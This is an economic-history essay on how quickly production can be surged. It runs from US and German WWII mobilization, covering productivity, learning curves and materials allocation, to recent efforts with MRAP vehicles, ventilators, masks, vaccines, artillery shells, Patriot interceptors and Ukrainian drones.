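*World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (Field 2018) puts output growth from 1941 to 1948 at 1.98 per cent a year and labour growth at 1.94 per cent. *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field 2025) puts capital growth at 6.75 per cent. With weights of 0.3 on capital and 0.7 on labour, productivity growth, the part of output growth not accounted for by added capital and labour, was 1.98 − 2.03 − 1.36, or about −1.4 per cent a year.

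The estimated change in TFP depends heavily on whether government factories are counted. In 2018 Field counted only private capital, which grew by 3.9 per cent a year, and found that TFP fell by just 0.55 per cent. Almost all of the difference between that figure and −1.4 per cent comes from adding the plants that the government paid for. By 1944, government-owned capital was about half as large as private manufacturing capital.

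The wartime figures are less certain than those for 1941 to 1948 because munitions had no market prices. Field adjusts the value of munitions with the price index for consumer goods. A government index for defence goods, developed in the late 1970s and extended back to the war, shows prices falling. Using it would raise estimated output and productivity, but Field doubts that munitions prices fell. Wartime officials had poor data, so they assumed that munitions prices stayed flat.

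The Federal Reserve's index of industrial production does not show how much of the wartime growth in output came from learning and how much from added labour and machines. By 1944, more than half of the index was based on hours worked, marked up by mostly optimistic guesses about productivity, so a measure of wartime productivity derived from it would largely reflect those guesses.

Comparing 1941 with 1948 avoids most of these problems, because both were essentially peacetime years. Only about 5 per cent of American defence spending from 1940 to 1945 came before Pearl Harbor. But this comparison shows the war's lasting effects, and forecasting a surge requires knowing what happened during the war.

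The economist Robert Gordon still disagrees with Field. In 2016 he argued that the lessons of the shipyards applied to all of manufacturing and that their benefits were permanent, because people do not forget technical progress. Field replies that most of the learning concerned particular weapons, which the country soon stopped making. Field's estimate of how much productivity fell during the war could easily be wrong, but other military build-ups make a fall plausible. Labour productivity in American manufacturing was lower in 1919 than in 1914, and a study that combined the Korean, Vietnam and Reagan build-ups found that manufacturing productivity fell in the first years of each.

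### How plants can learn while the sector declines

Mobilization moves workers from making products they know well to making products they have never made. Suppose every worker in a country makes cars, and producing one unit of value takes an hour. The government then moves 40 per cent of them to weapons, roughly the share of American manufacturing that went into munitions in 1944. At first a unit of value in weapons takes two hours, so average productivity falls to 80 per cent of its old level. With practice the time drops to 1.4 hours. Every weapons plant now needs 30 per cent less labour per unit than when it started, but average productivity is still only 89 per cent of its old level.

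The same thing can happen when one weapon replaces another. Field describes a factory that stops making B-24 bombers, changes its special tools and starts on the larger B-29. Hours per plane fall during each production run, but the first B-29s are far more expensive than the last B-24s. On average, a B-29 cost about three times as much as a B-24. If one B-29 was worth three B-24s to the air force, productivity did not fall. If it was worth only two, the factory was producing less value per dollar, even though its costs fell in almost every month.

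Shortages also reduced productivity. From 1942 firms hoarded scarce materials, and production stopped and started as parts ran out. *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* attributes the productivity decline mainly to sudden changes in products, with the loss of natural rubber making it worse. Manufacturers also had little reason to save money because many contracts reimbursed their costs.

Productivity gains in the aircraft industry are compatible with a fall in productivity across manufacturing. From January 1942, hours and floor space in aircraft plants both rose about 2.5-fold and the number of planes produced rose 3.5-fold, from which Ilzetzki infers a TFP gain of about 35 per cent. Measured by the weight of planes, the gain was roughly 250 per cent, although that may partly reflect the move to larger planes. These figures compare aircraft plants with their own earlier performance,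 so they do not show whether the same workers and machines would have produced more value in the industries they had left.

### What a forecaster can expect from repetition

For a complicated product made in long runs, practice might reasonably cut labour per unit by about 14 per cent each time cumulative output doubles. A figure of 20 per cent probably already includes some improvement over time, so a forecaster who uses it should not add a separate allowance for that improvement. For total cost across many kinds of product, the wartime evidence supports a reduction of only 4 to 7 per cent per doubling.

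At these learning rates, most of the growth has to come from added inputs. If output and cumulative output both rise tenfold, the labour required rises by a factor of 10^(1 − b), which is about six at 14 per cent per doubling and about five at 20 per cent. Floor space in the aircraft plants grew as fast as hours worked, so it is reasonable to assume that plant has to grow about as much as labour. Materials need to grow almost tenfold, because practice does little to reduce the aluminium in a plane.

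The learning curve should be applied to the unit that researchers measured, usually one product in one plant. American industry made about 60,000 planes before the war and about 300,000 during it, so its cumulative output doubled only 2.6 times. Willow Run's cumulative output doubled almost eight times between the end of 1942 and the end of 1944. Applying a plant's doublings to an established industry would greatly exaggerate the saving.

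A redesign also takes away some of the benefit. Benkard (1999), in *Learning and Forgetting*, found that aircraft makers lost experience over time and carried only part of it over to a plane's next generation. A forecaster who expects frequent redesigns should therefore move N partway back towards its starting value at each one.

A forecast for manufacturing as a whole should not include productivity gains in the first three or four years. If Field is right, converting to unfamiliar products would lower productivity at first, so labour and machines together would have to grow faster than output.

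## What central planning sped up and what it got wrong

American factories lost output to shortages and hoarding partly because the government had no reliable way to decide who would get scarce materials. If the war economies came close to having one well-informed director, the wartime pace may be near the best that central direction alone can achieve. But a better planner could have increased output more if rival agencies were working from poor figures.

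### Who was in charge

Bernard Baruch, who had headed the War Industries Board in the First World War, wanted one powerful agency under one executive. Roosevelt replied that the country did not need a "Poobah, Czar, or Akoond of Swat", as Landon-Lane and Rockoff recount in *The Paradox of Planning* (1996). The Office of Production Management, which began work in January 1941, had two heads, Knudsen and the union leader Sidney Hillman. In August Roosevelt set up another board above it. As a member of that board, Knudsen outranked its executive director, Donald Nelson, but Nelson gave orders to Knudsen's office.

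The War Production Board took over in January 1942 under a single chief, Nelson, a former purchasing executive at the retailer Sears. It could compel any producer to accept war orders. But by April, Nelson had let the army and navy place their own contracts without the board's approval. Truman's Senate committee later blamed many of Nelson's troubles on that decision. Gropman doubts that Nelson had a realistic alternative, since the services would have fought him and the board lacked the staff to judge so many contracts.

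Other agencies controlled labour, oil and rationing. *Full Tide of War*, part of the US Bureau of the Budget's history of wartime administration, reports that each serious shortage brought calls for a "czar" with full powers over one commodity. When the official in charge of oil asked for wider powers in August 1942, the agencies concerned took four months to agree on which powers he should have.

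Military leaders repeatedly asked to run the whole economy, but a single military director might have made worse decisions. General Brehon Somervell, the army's head of supply, insisted that coal mines did not need repair parts. Soviet leaders had similarly diverted so many resources to arms production that they endangered the steel, power and food it depended on.

### How the priority system failed

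At first the American government directed materials by rating contracts. Officials gave each contract a letter (A, B or C) and a number from 1 to 10, and manufacturers had to fill the higher-rated contracts first. But there was no limit on how many contracts could receive the top rating.

An official who gave a contract a low priority rating risked blame if it was late, so officials tended to rate everything A-1. Contractors could also pass ratings on to their suppliers, and they too chose the highest. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later added higher ones, up to AAA. A top rating had become a "hunting license", which let a contractor look for materials but did not guarantee them. In the summer and autumn of 1942, scores and perhaps hundreds of production lines stopped briefly because materials had run out.

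The board then tried the Production Requirements Plan, under which manufacturers reported their contracts and stocks and the board decided how much material each could buy. The board had too few staff and too little time to make so many decisions, and some of its own officials opposed the scheme. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Raw Materials Distribution*, as late as January 1943 nobody had devised a way to find out how much material the war programmes required.

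### The Controlled Materials Plan

In November 1942 the War Production Board announced a simpler system, designed by the investment banker Ferdinand Eberstadt. The board's instructions to industry, the *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942), covered carbon steel, alloy steel, copper and aluminium.

Contractors first listed how much of each metal went into one unit of their product, including the parts that suppliers made. The War Department, the navy and five other agencies used these lists to estimate how much metal their programmes needed. The board compared the total with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment. Each agency had to fit its programmes to its allotment and divide it among its main contractors, who passed part of their share to their suppliers. Each order to a mill carried an allotment number, which worked like a ration ticket. Cheating could bring a year in prison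 and a $10,000 fine.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff point out that this was a retreat from detailed planning, although people often describe it as the moment when the United States adopted central planning. The board now rationed only three basic metals and left most other decisions to agencies and contractors.

Suppose, for example, that mills can supply 100 tons of aluminium a month. The army wants 40 bombers and the navy wants 40 patrol planes. Each plane needs one ton for its wings and one for its fuselage, so the two programmes need 160 tons. Under the priority system, all four parts orders carry an A-1 rating, so the mills fill them in the order they arrive, and both wing orders happen to arrive first. Under the Controlled Materials Plan, the board allots 60 tons to the army and 40 to the navy, and each service cuts its programme to fit.

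| | Priority ratings | Controlled Materials Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Army wings | 40 tons | 30 tons |
| Navy wings | 40 tons | 20 tons |
| Army fuselages | 20 tons | 30 tons |
| Navy fuselages | 0 tons | 20 tons |
| Complete planes | 20 | 50 |

With ratings, the same metal yields 20 planes and 60 sets of wings without fuselages. The spare wings may be used if fuselages arrive later, but until then they tie up 60 tons of aluminium. Each supplier also has a reason to order early and hoard, which makes the shortage worse.

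Planners could not fix a shortage of finished components by allotting metal. In early 1943 the navy's escort ships, the army's aviation-fuel plants and the synthetic rubber programme all needed scarce parts. According to Time's *Struggle for Power*, the head of the rubber programme had to settle for 43.6 per cent of what he wanted.

### Whether the plan caused the surge

The Controlled Materials Plan became famous because munitions output nearly doubled between 1942 and 1943. The War Production Board's own figures, in 1943 costs, cast doubt on the journalist Eliot Janeway's 1951 claim that the plan had "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower".

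| | Munitions output (billion dollars) | Multiplier on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.8 | – |
| 1941 | 8.5 | 3.0 |
| 1942 | 31.6 | 3.7 |
| 1943 | 56.4 | 1.8 |
| 1944 | 61.3 | 1.1 |

Output grew fastest in 1942, under the failing priority system. The Controlled Materials Plan took partial effect in April 1943 and became compulsory in July, when monthly munitions output had already reached 86 per cent of its wartime peak. Landon-Lane and Rockoff tested the monthly figures for changes in trend and found that output growth for most types of munitions sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed in late 1943 or 1944. Only ammunition sped up again in between, in February 1943, before the plan began.

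The shortage of metal had also eased. In the last quarter of 1943 the agencies asked for 27 per cent more carbon steel than the board expected mills to produce, but they did not pass on all the metal they received. They allotted only 88 per cent of the aluminium supply to their main contractors. If metal had still been very scarce, contractors would have wanted every ton.

The plan may still have helped a little. Output per hour in the merchant shipyards rose about 12 per cent between July 1943 and its peak later that year, though long production runs probably explain most of the gain. In a statistical comparison that adjusted for falling unemployment, the plan's estimated effect was positive for most munitions but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The estimate for aircraft was negative. The office that allocated aluminium parts to aircraft makers had overstated its needs for two quarters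 and avoided the cuts the plan was supposed to force.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff compare the mobilization to a gold rush. The government offered to pay well for munitions and factories, so firms and workers hurried to supply them, and output rose when the new plants were ready. The dates make this explanation more convincing than Janeway's. But the government also made central decisions that had large effects, such as paying for most of the aircraft plants and banning car production. Good rationing might still have helped in 1941 or early 1942, when factories were short of metal, even though the actual plan arrived too late.

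### The feasibility dispute

While officials argued about how to divide materials, Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets, two economists at the War Production Board, asked whether the whole programme was possible. Nathan chaired the board's Planning Committee, and Kuznets ran its research section. They forecast national income, worked out how much of it could go to war, and compared military orders with the supply of raw materials, machine tools and workers.

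The committee had its first figures on 20 February 1942, according to the Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946).

| | 1942 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected national income | $105–110 billion | About $125 billion |
| Feasible munitions and war construction | $40 billion | $60 billion |
| Soldiers' pay and food, in addition | $7 billion | $10 billion |

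In December 1941, the plans for 1942 called for $35 billion of munitions, which was within the limit. The government then added merchant ships, warships, factories and aid to allies, and by February the total was $47 billion, 17.5 per cent over the limit. The full programme called for $140 to 150 billion of spending by September 1943. The committee estimated that only about $85 billion was possible from January 1942 to that date, if production in 1943 were spread evenly over the year. Nelson knew the estimate for 1942 and still chose the higher goal.

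Kuznets then wrote a longer study, described in *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, the Hoover Institution's review of Lacey's book on the dispute. He expected shortages of rubber, nickel and explosives in 1942, with copper, zinc, steel and aluminium also running short in 1943. Toolmakers would need more than two years to meet the programme's 1942 requirements for some machine tools. The programme also needed more workers than the country had. Nathan recommended stretching the goals for 1942 into 1943, which meant putting off the invasion of Europe until at least 1944.

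Somervell replied that the data were unreliable and that the differences were too small to justify changing every goal. He dismissed the authors as economists and statisticians with no knowledge of production, and wanted their report "carefully hidden from the eyes of thoughtful men". The two sides argued for two weeks that autumn, according to HistoryNet. The military then agreed that its goals should not far exceed the economy's maximum output, and Nelson agreed to a system for allotting materials in which the services would take part. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (Edelstein, 2001) concludes that the economists' work had an immediate effect on war spending in 1942 and 1943.

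Somervell was right that the limits were uncertain. National accounting was new, and Nelson underestimated what the economy could support at least once. In 1942 he objected when Roosevelt set a peak strength of 10.8 million for the armed forces, but the forces eventually exceeded that figure by more than a million and were well supplied. The economists' warning did not depend on an exact ceiling, though, because they had found many separate shortages, any of which could hold up the programme.

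### What overshooting would have done

An ambitious target can delay production even if it makes people work harder, because when every programme starts at once, each may get only some of what it needs. Suppose a country has enough steel to build ten factories a year. If it starts ten, it can finish all of them in the first year. If it starts 20 and divides the steel equally, it ends the year with 20 half-built factories and no output. It can finish all 20 in the second year, but it loses what the first ten would have produced during that year.

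The same thing can happen with parts. HistoryNet describes the likely result as aircraft without spark plugs and warships without watertight hatches. Even complete weapons, such as tanks, could have been useless if the country lacked the ships to carry its army and equipment abroad. Somervell himself assumed that every soldier sent abroad would need at least ten tons of cargo space for equipment and supplies.

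Mobilization wasted some resources. Gropman cites historians who found that the government helped build factories that had no prospect of getting enough raw material. Some locomotive works switched to tanks when the country needed locomotives more, and truck plants that switched to aircraft contributed to a later shortage of trucks. Cutting production goals could therefore increase the number of usable weapons.

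### Speer and the German "armaments miracle"

Germany seems to offer the clearest evidence that better central direction speeds up production. After Albert Speer became armaments minister in February 1942, an official index of arms output rose from 100 to 330 by July 1944, despite heavy bombing. Admirers credited him with reducing the number of weapon types, making firms share their methods, and switching from contracts that repaid firms' costs to fixed-price contracts, which let firms keep some of what they saved.

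Speer's ministry chose the first two months of 1942 as the starting point for its armaments index, which made his record look better. Budraß, Scherner and Streb point out in *Demystifying the German "armament miracle" during World War II* (2005) that output was unusually low in those months. The index also counted weapons made in occupied countries and older equipment that factories had only repaired.

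The three historians examined the annual audits of seven firms that made up about half of the German aircraft industry, and found that the important reforms came before Speer took office. The air ministry introduced fixed prices in 1937. In 1938 it started a programme to build one bomber, the Junkers Ju 88, in very large numbers. Several firms made different sections, and Junkers shared its methods with them. The average time to build the plane fell from 100,000 hours in October 1939 to 15,317 in August 1941, six months before Speer's appointment.

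Across the seven firms, output per worker rose 17.3 per cent a year in 1938 and 1939, but only 3.5 per cent in 1942 and 3.7 per cent in 1943. The firms had also been adding factories and workers quickly since before 1941. In a later article, Budrass, Scherner and Streb (2009) report that investment began before the war and was especially high in the war's early years. Output therefore rose under Speer partly because plants begun earlier were ready and their managers had learned how to run them.

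Learning continued after Speer arrived. Junkers needed only about 7,000 hours per bomber by 1943, and the yearly productivity figures understate the gains because aircraft prices were falling. Aircraft are also an imperfect test of Speer's influence, since the air ministry controlled their production until March 1944. The audits provide little evidence about tanks or ammunition, which he did control.

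Aircraft output then rose from 1,323 planes in February 1944 to 3,538 in September, after Speer's ministry and the air ministry set up a joint Fighter Staff. In *The Wages of Destruction*, the economic historian Adam Tooze finds that much of this increase also began before the Fighter Staff existed. Even the simplest fighter took six months to make from raw material, so measures taken in late February could not have their full effect before August. In 1943 the air ministry had obtained 560,000 more workers and begun to expand engine production. That autumn it proposed a large fighter programme, which Speer's officials called unachievable. They adopted almost the same programme nine months later, once they controlled aircraft production.

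The Fighter Staff did contribute. It had first claim on materials, food and transport, and Speer told journalists in June 1944 that it had brought in capacity from the tank industry. It also imposed a 72-hour week and relied on brutal forced labour, including concentration camp prisoners. Tooze told the historian Laurence Rees that any industrial economy would make such gains if its government moved resources ruthlessly towards a single target. The growth in output of one weapon therefore overstates the growth in arms production as a whole.

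The German evidence does not show that central planning was unimportant, because the air ministry's choice of one bomber in 1938 was itself central planning. It suggests that good decisions may take years to raise output, and that whoever is in office by then may get the credit. Bad decisions could reduce productivity much sooner. The air ministry moved Heinkel's Oranienburg plant from complete bombers to Ju 88 wings, then to a different bomber and finally to fighters, and the plant's output per worker fell during these changes. In 1943 the ministry told another firm, Henschel, to prepare to build a new heavy fighter, then withdrew the order when the preparations were almost complete.

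### Which delays a better planner could have avoided

Some wartime delays came from poor information, rivalry or bargaining. The durations below come from historians' accounts or from the dates they give.

| Delay | Main cause | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| American aircraft contracts, 1940 | Bargaining over profits and taxes | Most of the summer |
| Car production after the first agreed cut | Bargaining, and fear of losing customers | 6 months |
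| Military goals above the feasible level | Rivalry and disputed figures | About 8 months from first estimate to compromise |
| Powers of the American oil agency | Rivalry | 4 months |
| Controlled Materials Plan, from announcement to compulsory use | Shortage of experienced staff, and paperwork | 8 months |
| Overstated aluminium needs for aircraft | Poor information and rivalry | 6 months |
| German fighter programme, rejected and then adopted | Rivalry | 9 months |

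Better information would not have prevented all of these problems. The carmakers put off conversion to keep selling cars, and Nelson chose the higher goal despite the economists' estimate. A director would also have needed the authority to overrule firms and generals, and the willingness to accept bad news.

Other delays came from the work itself. According to Cancian and colleagues, the figure for artillery is from the First World War, when American industry already had British and French designs.

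| Step | Duration |
|---|---|
| Delivery of machine tools | 6 to 12 months |
| New American aircraft assembly plant, to full operation | 31 months on average |
| Artillery, from first order to quantity production | 12 to 18 months |
| Simple German fighter, from raw material to finished plane | 6 months |
| Cutting the hours needed for a Ju 88 by 85 per cent | 22 months |

These times could have been shorter, though no planner could have reduced them to zero. The 31 months for an assembly plant, for example, include time contractors lost to design changes and to waiting for tools that other programmes had claimed.

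The avoidable delays lengthened the mobilization by less than their sum, because many overlapped and some held up committees but not factories. For aircraft, a rough upper estimate of the time that could have been saved is 14 months. If the American government had responded to the fall of France in June 1940 by immediately ordering every assembly plant it would need, then at the average pace they would all have been in full operation by January 1943, whereas aircraft output actually peaked in March 1944. The real saving would have been smaller, because toolmakers could not have equipped so many plants at once.

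## Surges since 2007: vehicles, pandemic supplies, shells and drones

During the Second World War, governments could order whole industries to switch products, and the United States could also draw on millions of idle workers. Since 2007, governments have several times tried to raise output of a single product quickly without either advantage, with widely varying results. China's output of face masks rose 12-fold in one month of 2020, while American output of artillery shells has grown by about a quarter a year since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Shell output has grown about as fast as total American industrial output did between 1939 and 1944, but much more slowly than output of aircraft or tanks did in that period.

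### Mine-resistant vehicles

In February 2005, US Marine commanders urgently requested 1,169 vehicles that could protect their crews from roadside bombs. The Marine Corps chose Humvees with extra armour, and commanders kept asking for something stronger for the next 18 months. *Rapid Acquisition of MRAP Vehicles* (Sullivan 2009), testimony from Congress's audit agency, dates the first contract for Mine Resistant Ambush Protected vehicles (MRAPs) to November 2006. The Marine Corps therefore took 21 months to place an order, and the manufacturer began delivering three months later.

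The Pentagon bought only existing designs. It gave contracts to nine companies and ordered at least four vehicles from each for testing. One company could not deliver its test vehicles in time and another's did not meet the minimum requirements, so the Marine Corps ended both contracts. In May 2007 the Secretary of Defense made the programme the Pentagon's highest priority. He also gave it a "DX" rating, which obliged suppliers to fill its orders before any without that rating. The Pentagon paid to expand the production of steel and tyres, which it expected to run short, and the army relaxed its limits on foreign armour steel. Some manufacturers bought steel or new facilities at their own risk before they had orders.

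Factories built 10 MRAP vehicles in February 2007. They had built 6,935 by March 2008, at least 9,121 by May 2008 and 16,204 by July 2009. These totals imply a rate of about 1,100 a month in the spring of 2008, roughly twice the average before or after, so output peaked within about 18 months of the first contract. Chrysler's Detroit tank arsenal had taken 28 months to reach about 900 tanks a month, although it was a single plant and several companies shared the MRAP orders.

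Finished vehicles still had to go to a government centre in Charleston, South Carolina, for radios and other equipment. The Pentagon expected to miss its goal of sending 3,500 to Iraq by the end of 2007, according to Defense News' *30 Years*. In July 2009, about 2,350 finished vehicles were not yet in the field.

The Pentagon also saved time by testing vehicles while factories were building them, and it ordered thousands before operational testing began. Some later needed modifications. The vehicles also performed poorly off-road, and they were harder to maintain because they came from several manufacturers. Sullivan thinks other programmes could also use proven designs and competing suppliers, but could not copy the emergency funding or the top priority. The wartime rating system had already failed because too many contracts had top priority.

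### Ventilators and masks

In March 2020 General Motors began working with Ventec, a small company in Washington state that made about 200 ventilators a month. They set up assembly at a General Motors electronics plant in Indiana and delivered the first machines in mid-April, about a month after their first talks. By the end of August they had delivered 30,000, an average of more than 6,000 a month. Ford and General Electric's healthcare division delivered another 50,000 that summer, using a simpler design from Airon, a small Florida company that had been making about three a day.

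The carmakers moved much faster than they had in 1942 because they didn't need to wait for heavy machine tools. Workers assembled the ventilators largely by hand from purchased parts, so the hardest task was finding enough parts. Both teams also started from existing designs. In Britain, too, the large deliveries came from existing or adapted ventilators, and the government bought none of the new machines that the vacuum-cleaner company Dyson designed.

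Faster production again meant lower quality. Ford's ventilator ran on compressed gas and lacked many features of an intensive-care model. By September 2020 the US government had more than 100,000 ventilators in its stockpile and was ending contracts with some other manufacturers early.

China was already the world's largest maker of face masks, with a capacity of about 20 million a day. Its planning agency reported that output reached 116 million a day on 29 February 2020, 12 times the figure for 1 February. Capacity rose only about fivefold, but output rose more because many factories had been closed for the new year holiday on 1 February. In proportional terms, about a third of the increase in output came from restarting and fully using existing plants, and the rest from new capacity.

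Mask machines are simple, and companies from other industries built or bought them within weeks. The electric-car maker BYD was producing 5 million masks a day by mid-March. Melt-blown fabric, the layer of fine plastic fibres that filters the air, was scarce, and its price rose more than tenfold. The state oil company Sinopec built a plant to make it in Beijing in 12 days. Many of the new masks were of poor quality. The Netherlands recalled about 600,000 that March, and China tightened its export checks soon afterwards.

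Spare capacity helped the American manufacturer 3M double its worldwide output of respirator masks in about two months. The company had kept this capacity for emergencies since the SARS epidemic of 2002 and 2003.

### Vaccines made before the trials ended

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and regulators in Britain and the United States authorized the first vaccine that December. Manufacturers had doses ready because they had started production before knowing whether the vaccine worked. The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, supported six vaccines and paid several companies to build up production during their trials.

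The reasoning is easy to write down. Let p be the chance that a vaccine works, V the value of having doses ready when the trial ends, and C the cost of making them. If the vaccine works, the manufacturer would have had to pay C anyway. If it fails, the money is lost. Producing early is therefore worthwhile when

pV > (1 − p)C

With an even chance of success, the value of a head start (V) only has to exceed the cost of the doses (C). In a pandemic that was killing thousands of people a day, a head start of a few months was worth far more than that.

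Early production still did not deliver large quantities of vaccine immediately. Pfizer halved its forecast for 2020 from 100 million doses to 50 million, partly because raw materials were slow to arrive. By the end of January 2021 American suppliers had released about 64 million doses, a third of what they had promised for the end of March. Experienced staff, special lipids, filters and the plastic bags that line bioreactors were all scarce. By September 2021 the world's manufacturers were making about 1.5 billion doses a month, according to the industry's own figures.

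Converting a suitable plant saved a lot of time. BioNTech, the German company that developed Pfizer's vaccine, bought a working biotechnology factory in Marburg and took on its trained workforce in the autumn of 2020, and began making vaccine there in February 2021. Less experienced plants had more trouble. In March 2021 a contractor in Baltimore admitted contaminating a batch that would have made up to 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine.

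The vaccine and MRAP programmes both began production before testing was finished, but they spread the risk across several suppliers. The US Army concentrated its risk more when it tried to increase shell production.

### American shells and the plant that produced none

The standard Western artillery shell is 155 mm in diameter. Before the invasion of Ukraine, the United States made about 14,000 a month. The army later set a goal of 100,000 a month by October 2025, but in March 2026 it was making 36,000, according to findings by the Pentagon's inspector general reported in Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026). The army spent $4.5 billion on production between February 2022 and September 2025, according to Vandiver (2026) in the military newspaper *Stars and Stripes*.

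The United States had little spare capacity for making munitions. After the Cold War, the Pentagon encouraged defence companies to merge and regarded spare capacity as wasteful, according to *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The number of leading aerospace and defence contractors fell from 51 to 5. By 2022 General Dynamics was the only American producer of metal bodies for 155 mm shells, mainly at a century-old plant in Scranton, Pennsylvania.

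One factory shapes the shell's metal body, then another fills it with explosive. The inspector general called the metal parts "the limiting factor" (quoted in Army Times, 2026). The table compares the plans for each metal-parts plant with its output in March 2026.

| Plant | Planned shell bodies a month | Actual shell bodies a month |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
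| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 101,000 | 46,000 |

The total is higher than the 36,000 rounds the army reported, perhaps because the army counted only finished ammunition. The two Pennsylvania plants were already making about 36,000 shell bodies a month in May 2024, and their output had not grown since, so most of the increase came in the first 27 months.

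The Mesquite plant was the only new one. Business Insider's *A new Howitzer ammo plant nearly doubles US production*, published in June 2024 soon after the plant opened, reports that it was built in 10 months. Almost two years later it had not made any usable shell bodies. As with the aircraft plants of 1941, the building was finished before the machinery was ready.

ProPublica, an investigative news organization, interviewed 36 current and former employees of General Dynamics and the government to find out what went wrong. In the autumn of 2022 General Dynamics offered the army a production line from the Turkish company Repkon. The line was available immediately, whereas General Dynamics would have had to buy conventional machinery piece by piece. But Repkon had designed it for an older shell made from a different steel. The army ordered three lines, although neither it nor General Dynamics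 had seen a complete one in operation.

Presses misshaped nearly every shell, robot arms caught fire and workers hit machines with sledgehammers to keep them going. General Dynamics missed eight deadlines, and the army halted two of the three lines in August 2025. ProPublica puts the cost at $533 million, compared with $469 million in the inspector general's report. General Dynamics calls ProPublica's account a mischaracterization but does not dispute any specific fact in it. Bloomberg's *General Dynamics Will Spend $200 Million to Reboot Ammo Plant* (June 2026) reported that the company would pay for a restart itself and end its partnership with Repkon.

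Army officials had called the project "high-risk, high reward". In terms of the vaccine formula, the value of a quick success was high, but the army had done little to find out p, the probability of success. It could have bought one line and tried it with the right steel. This would have delayed the project by some months if the line had worked, but saved much of the money and time if it hadn't.

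Solving the problem of metal parts would probably expose other bottlenecks. The United States stopped making TNT in 1986 and did not order a new TNT plant until November 2024. The Pentagon worries that the government's only factory for howitzer barrels can't keep up with demand (Peck 2026, *US Army seeks manufacturers for 155mm howitzer barrels amid boost in demand*). The army was also late to order new capacity, and did not sign a $635 million contract for an artillery complex in Iowa until August 2025 (Chambers 2025, *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility*).

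Some munitions programmes have done even worse. By late 2026 a contractor had delivered only 1.5 per cent of the new tank rounds due between 2021 and 2026 (Peck 2026, *Production delays snag the US Army’s new 120mm tank shell*). Lists of famous surges leave out disappointing cases like this one.

### Shells in Europe and Russia

In March 2023 the European Union promised Ukraine a million shells within a year. Its members delivered just over half of them by the deadline and took until about the end of 2024 to supply the rest. The EU's defence commissioner said in August 2025 that Europe's yearly production capacity had been about 300,000 rounds at the time of the invasion and would reach about 2 million by the end of 2025. Actual output was probably lower than capacity.

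Europe had more trouble supplying the explosive that fills a shell and the propellant that drives it out of the gun. Only a few plants made TNT or propellant. Propellant also requires nitrocellulose, usually made from cotton fibre, and much of that fibre came from China. When the EU awarded about €500 million to ammunition makers in March 2024, it put almost three-quarters into explosives and propellant.

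Russian output is much less certain. Business Insider reported estimates of 3 to 4.5 million shells a year in June 2024. Estonia's foreign intelligence service estimated in early 2026 that Russian production had risen from about 400,000 rounds in 2021 to 7 million in 2025. That would mean output doubled each year on average, close to the pace of American aircraft production from 1939 to 1944. But the Estonian total includes mortar bombs, tank rounds and rockets, and some other estimates include refurbished old shells. Russia also began with large Soviet-era plants running below capacity, so its growth does not show how quickly a country could build such an industry.

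### Interceptors ordered faster than factories can build them

The PAC-3 MSE is the most advanced interceptor missile for the Patriot air defence system. Its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, delivered 620 in 2025, over 60 per cent more than in 2023 (Lockheed Martin 2026). The 2023 total was therefore below about 390, and the annual multiplier was about 1.26, which gives a doubling time of roughly three years.

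Orders have grown much faster. In September 2025 the army ordered 1,970 of the missiles for $9.8 billion (Lockheed Martin, 2025), more than three years of production at the 2025 rate. The Pentagon then raised its yearly request from 341 missiles in the 2026 budget to 3,203 in the 2027 budget, according to CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* The United States had used about half of its Patriot interceptors in its war with Iran, and other countries also wanted more. By October 2026 Poland expected delays to its own deliveries (Sprenger, 2026, *Lockheed eyes fresh PAC-3 interceptor production options for Ukraine, Europe*).

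In July 2026 the Pentagon awarded Lockheed Martin a contract worth up to $58.6 billion to raise capacity to about 2,000 missiles a year by 2030. Going from 620 in 2025 to 2,000 in 2030 requires growth of 26% a year, so even with this much money, the plan only continues the recent growth rate.

The missiles and other advanced munitions take 25 to 51 months to manufacture after an order. CSIS explains that their designers focused on performance and did not plan for production in large numbers. Increasing output requires expanding both the final assembly plant and the companies that make rocket motors and other specialized parts. In September 2026 L3Harris, which makes rocket motors, received a $4.7 billion deal to support Patriot production (Giangreco, 2026, *L3Harris gets $4.7 billion deal to help boost Patriot interceptor production*). That month Lockheed Martin (2026) announced that General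 Motors' defence subsidiary had produced its first components for the missile in less than a month. This suggests that carmakers can still make some weapons parts quickly, but one early delivery does not show how soon they could increase the number of finished missiles.

Lockheed Martin is also developing the ACE, a simpler interceptor for less sophisticated threats, at half the price. It has a simpler motor and destroys its target with fragments, so it doesn't need a direct hit. Redesigning a product to make it easier to manufacture may increase output more than expanding the factories for the old one, if the army can accept lower performance.

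Funding is less certain than the size of the contracts suggests. Of the 3,203 interceptors in the 2027 request, 92 per cent depended on a separate spending bill that Congress had not passed. Senators complained that barely a third of the army's munitions plan was in its ordinary budget (Defense Daily, *Senate Defense Appropriators See ‘Risk’ With Army’s Reconciliation Plan*). In November 2026 Congress's auditors found that the Pentagon had no overall plan linking production and funding to what the armed forces needed (Peck 2026, *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns*). The War Production Board had struggled with much the same problem in 1943.

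### Ukraine's drones

The most common Ukrainian attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter carrying an explosive. Its operator steers it using goggles that show the view from its camera. Volunteers and small workshops began building FPV drones in 2022 from parts meant for hobby and racing drones. Ukraine's defence ministry reported that monthly supplies rose from 20,000 at the start of 2024 to 200,000 in early 2025.

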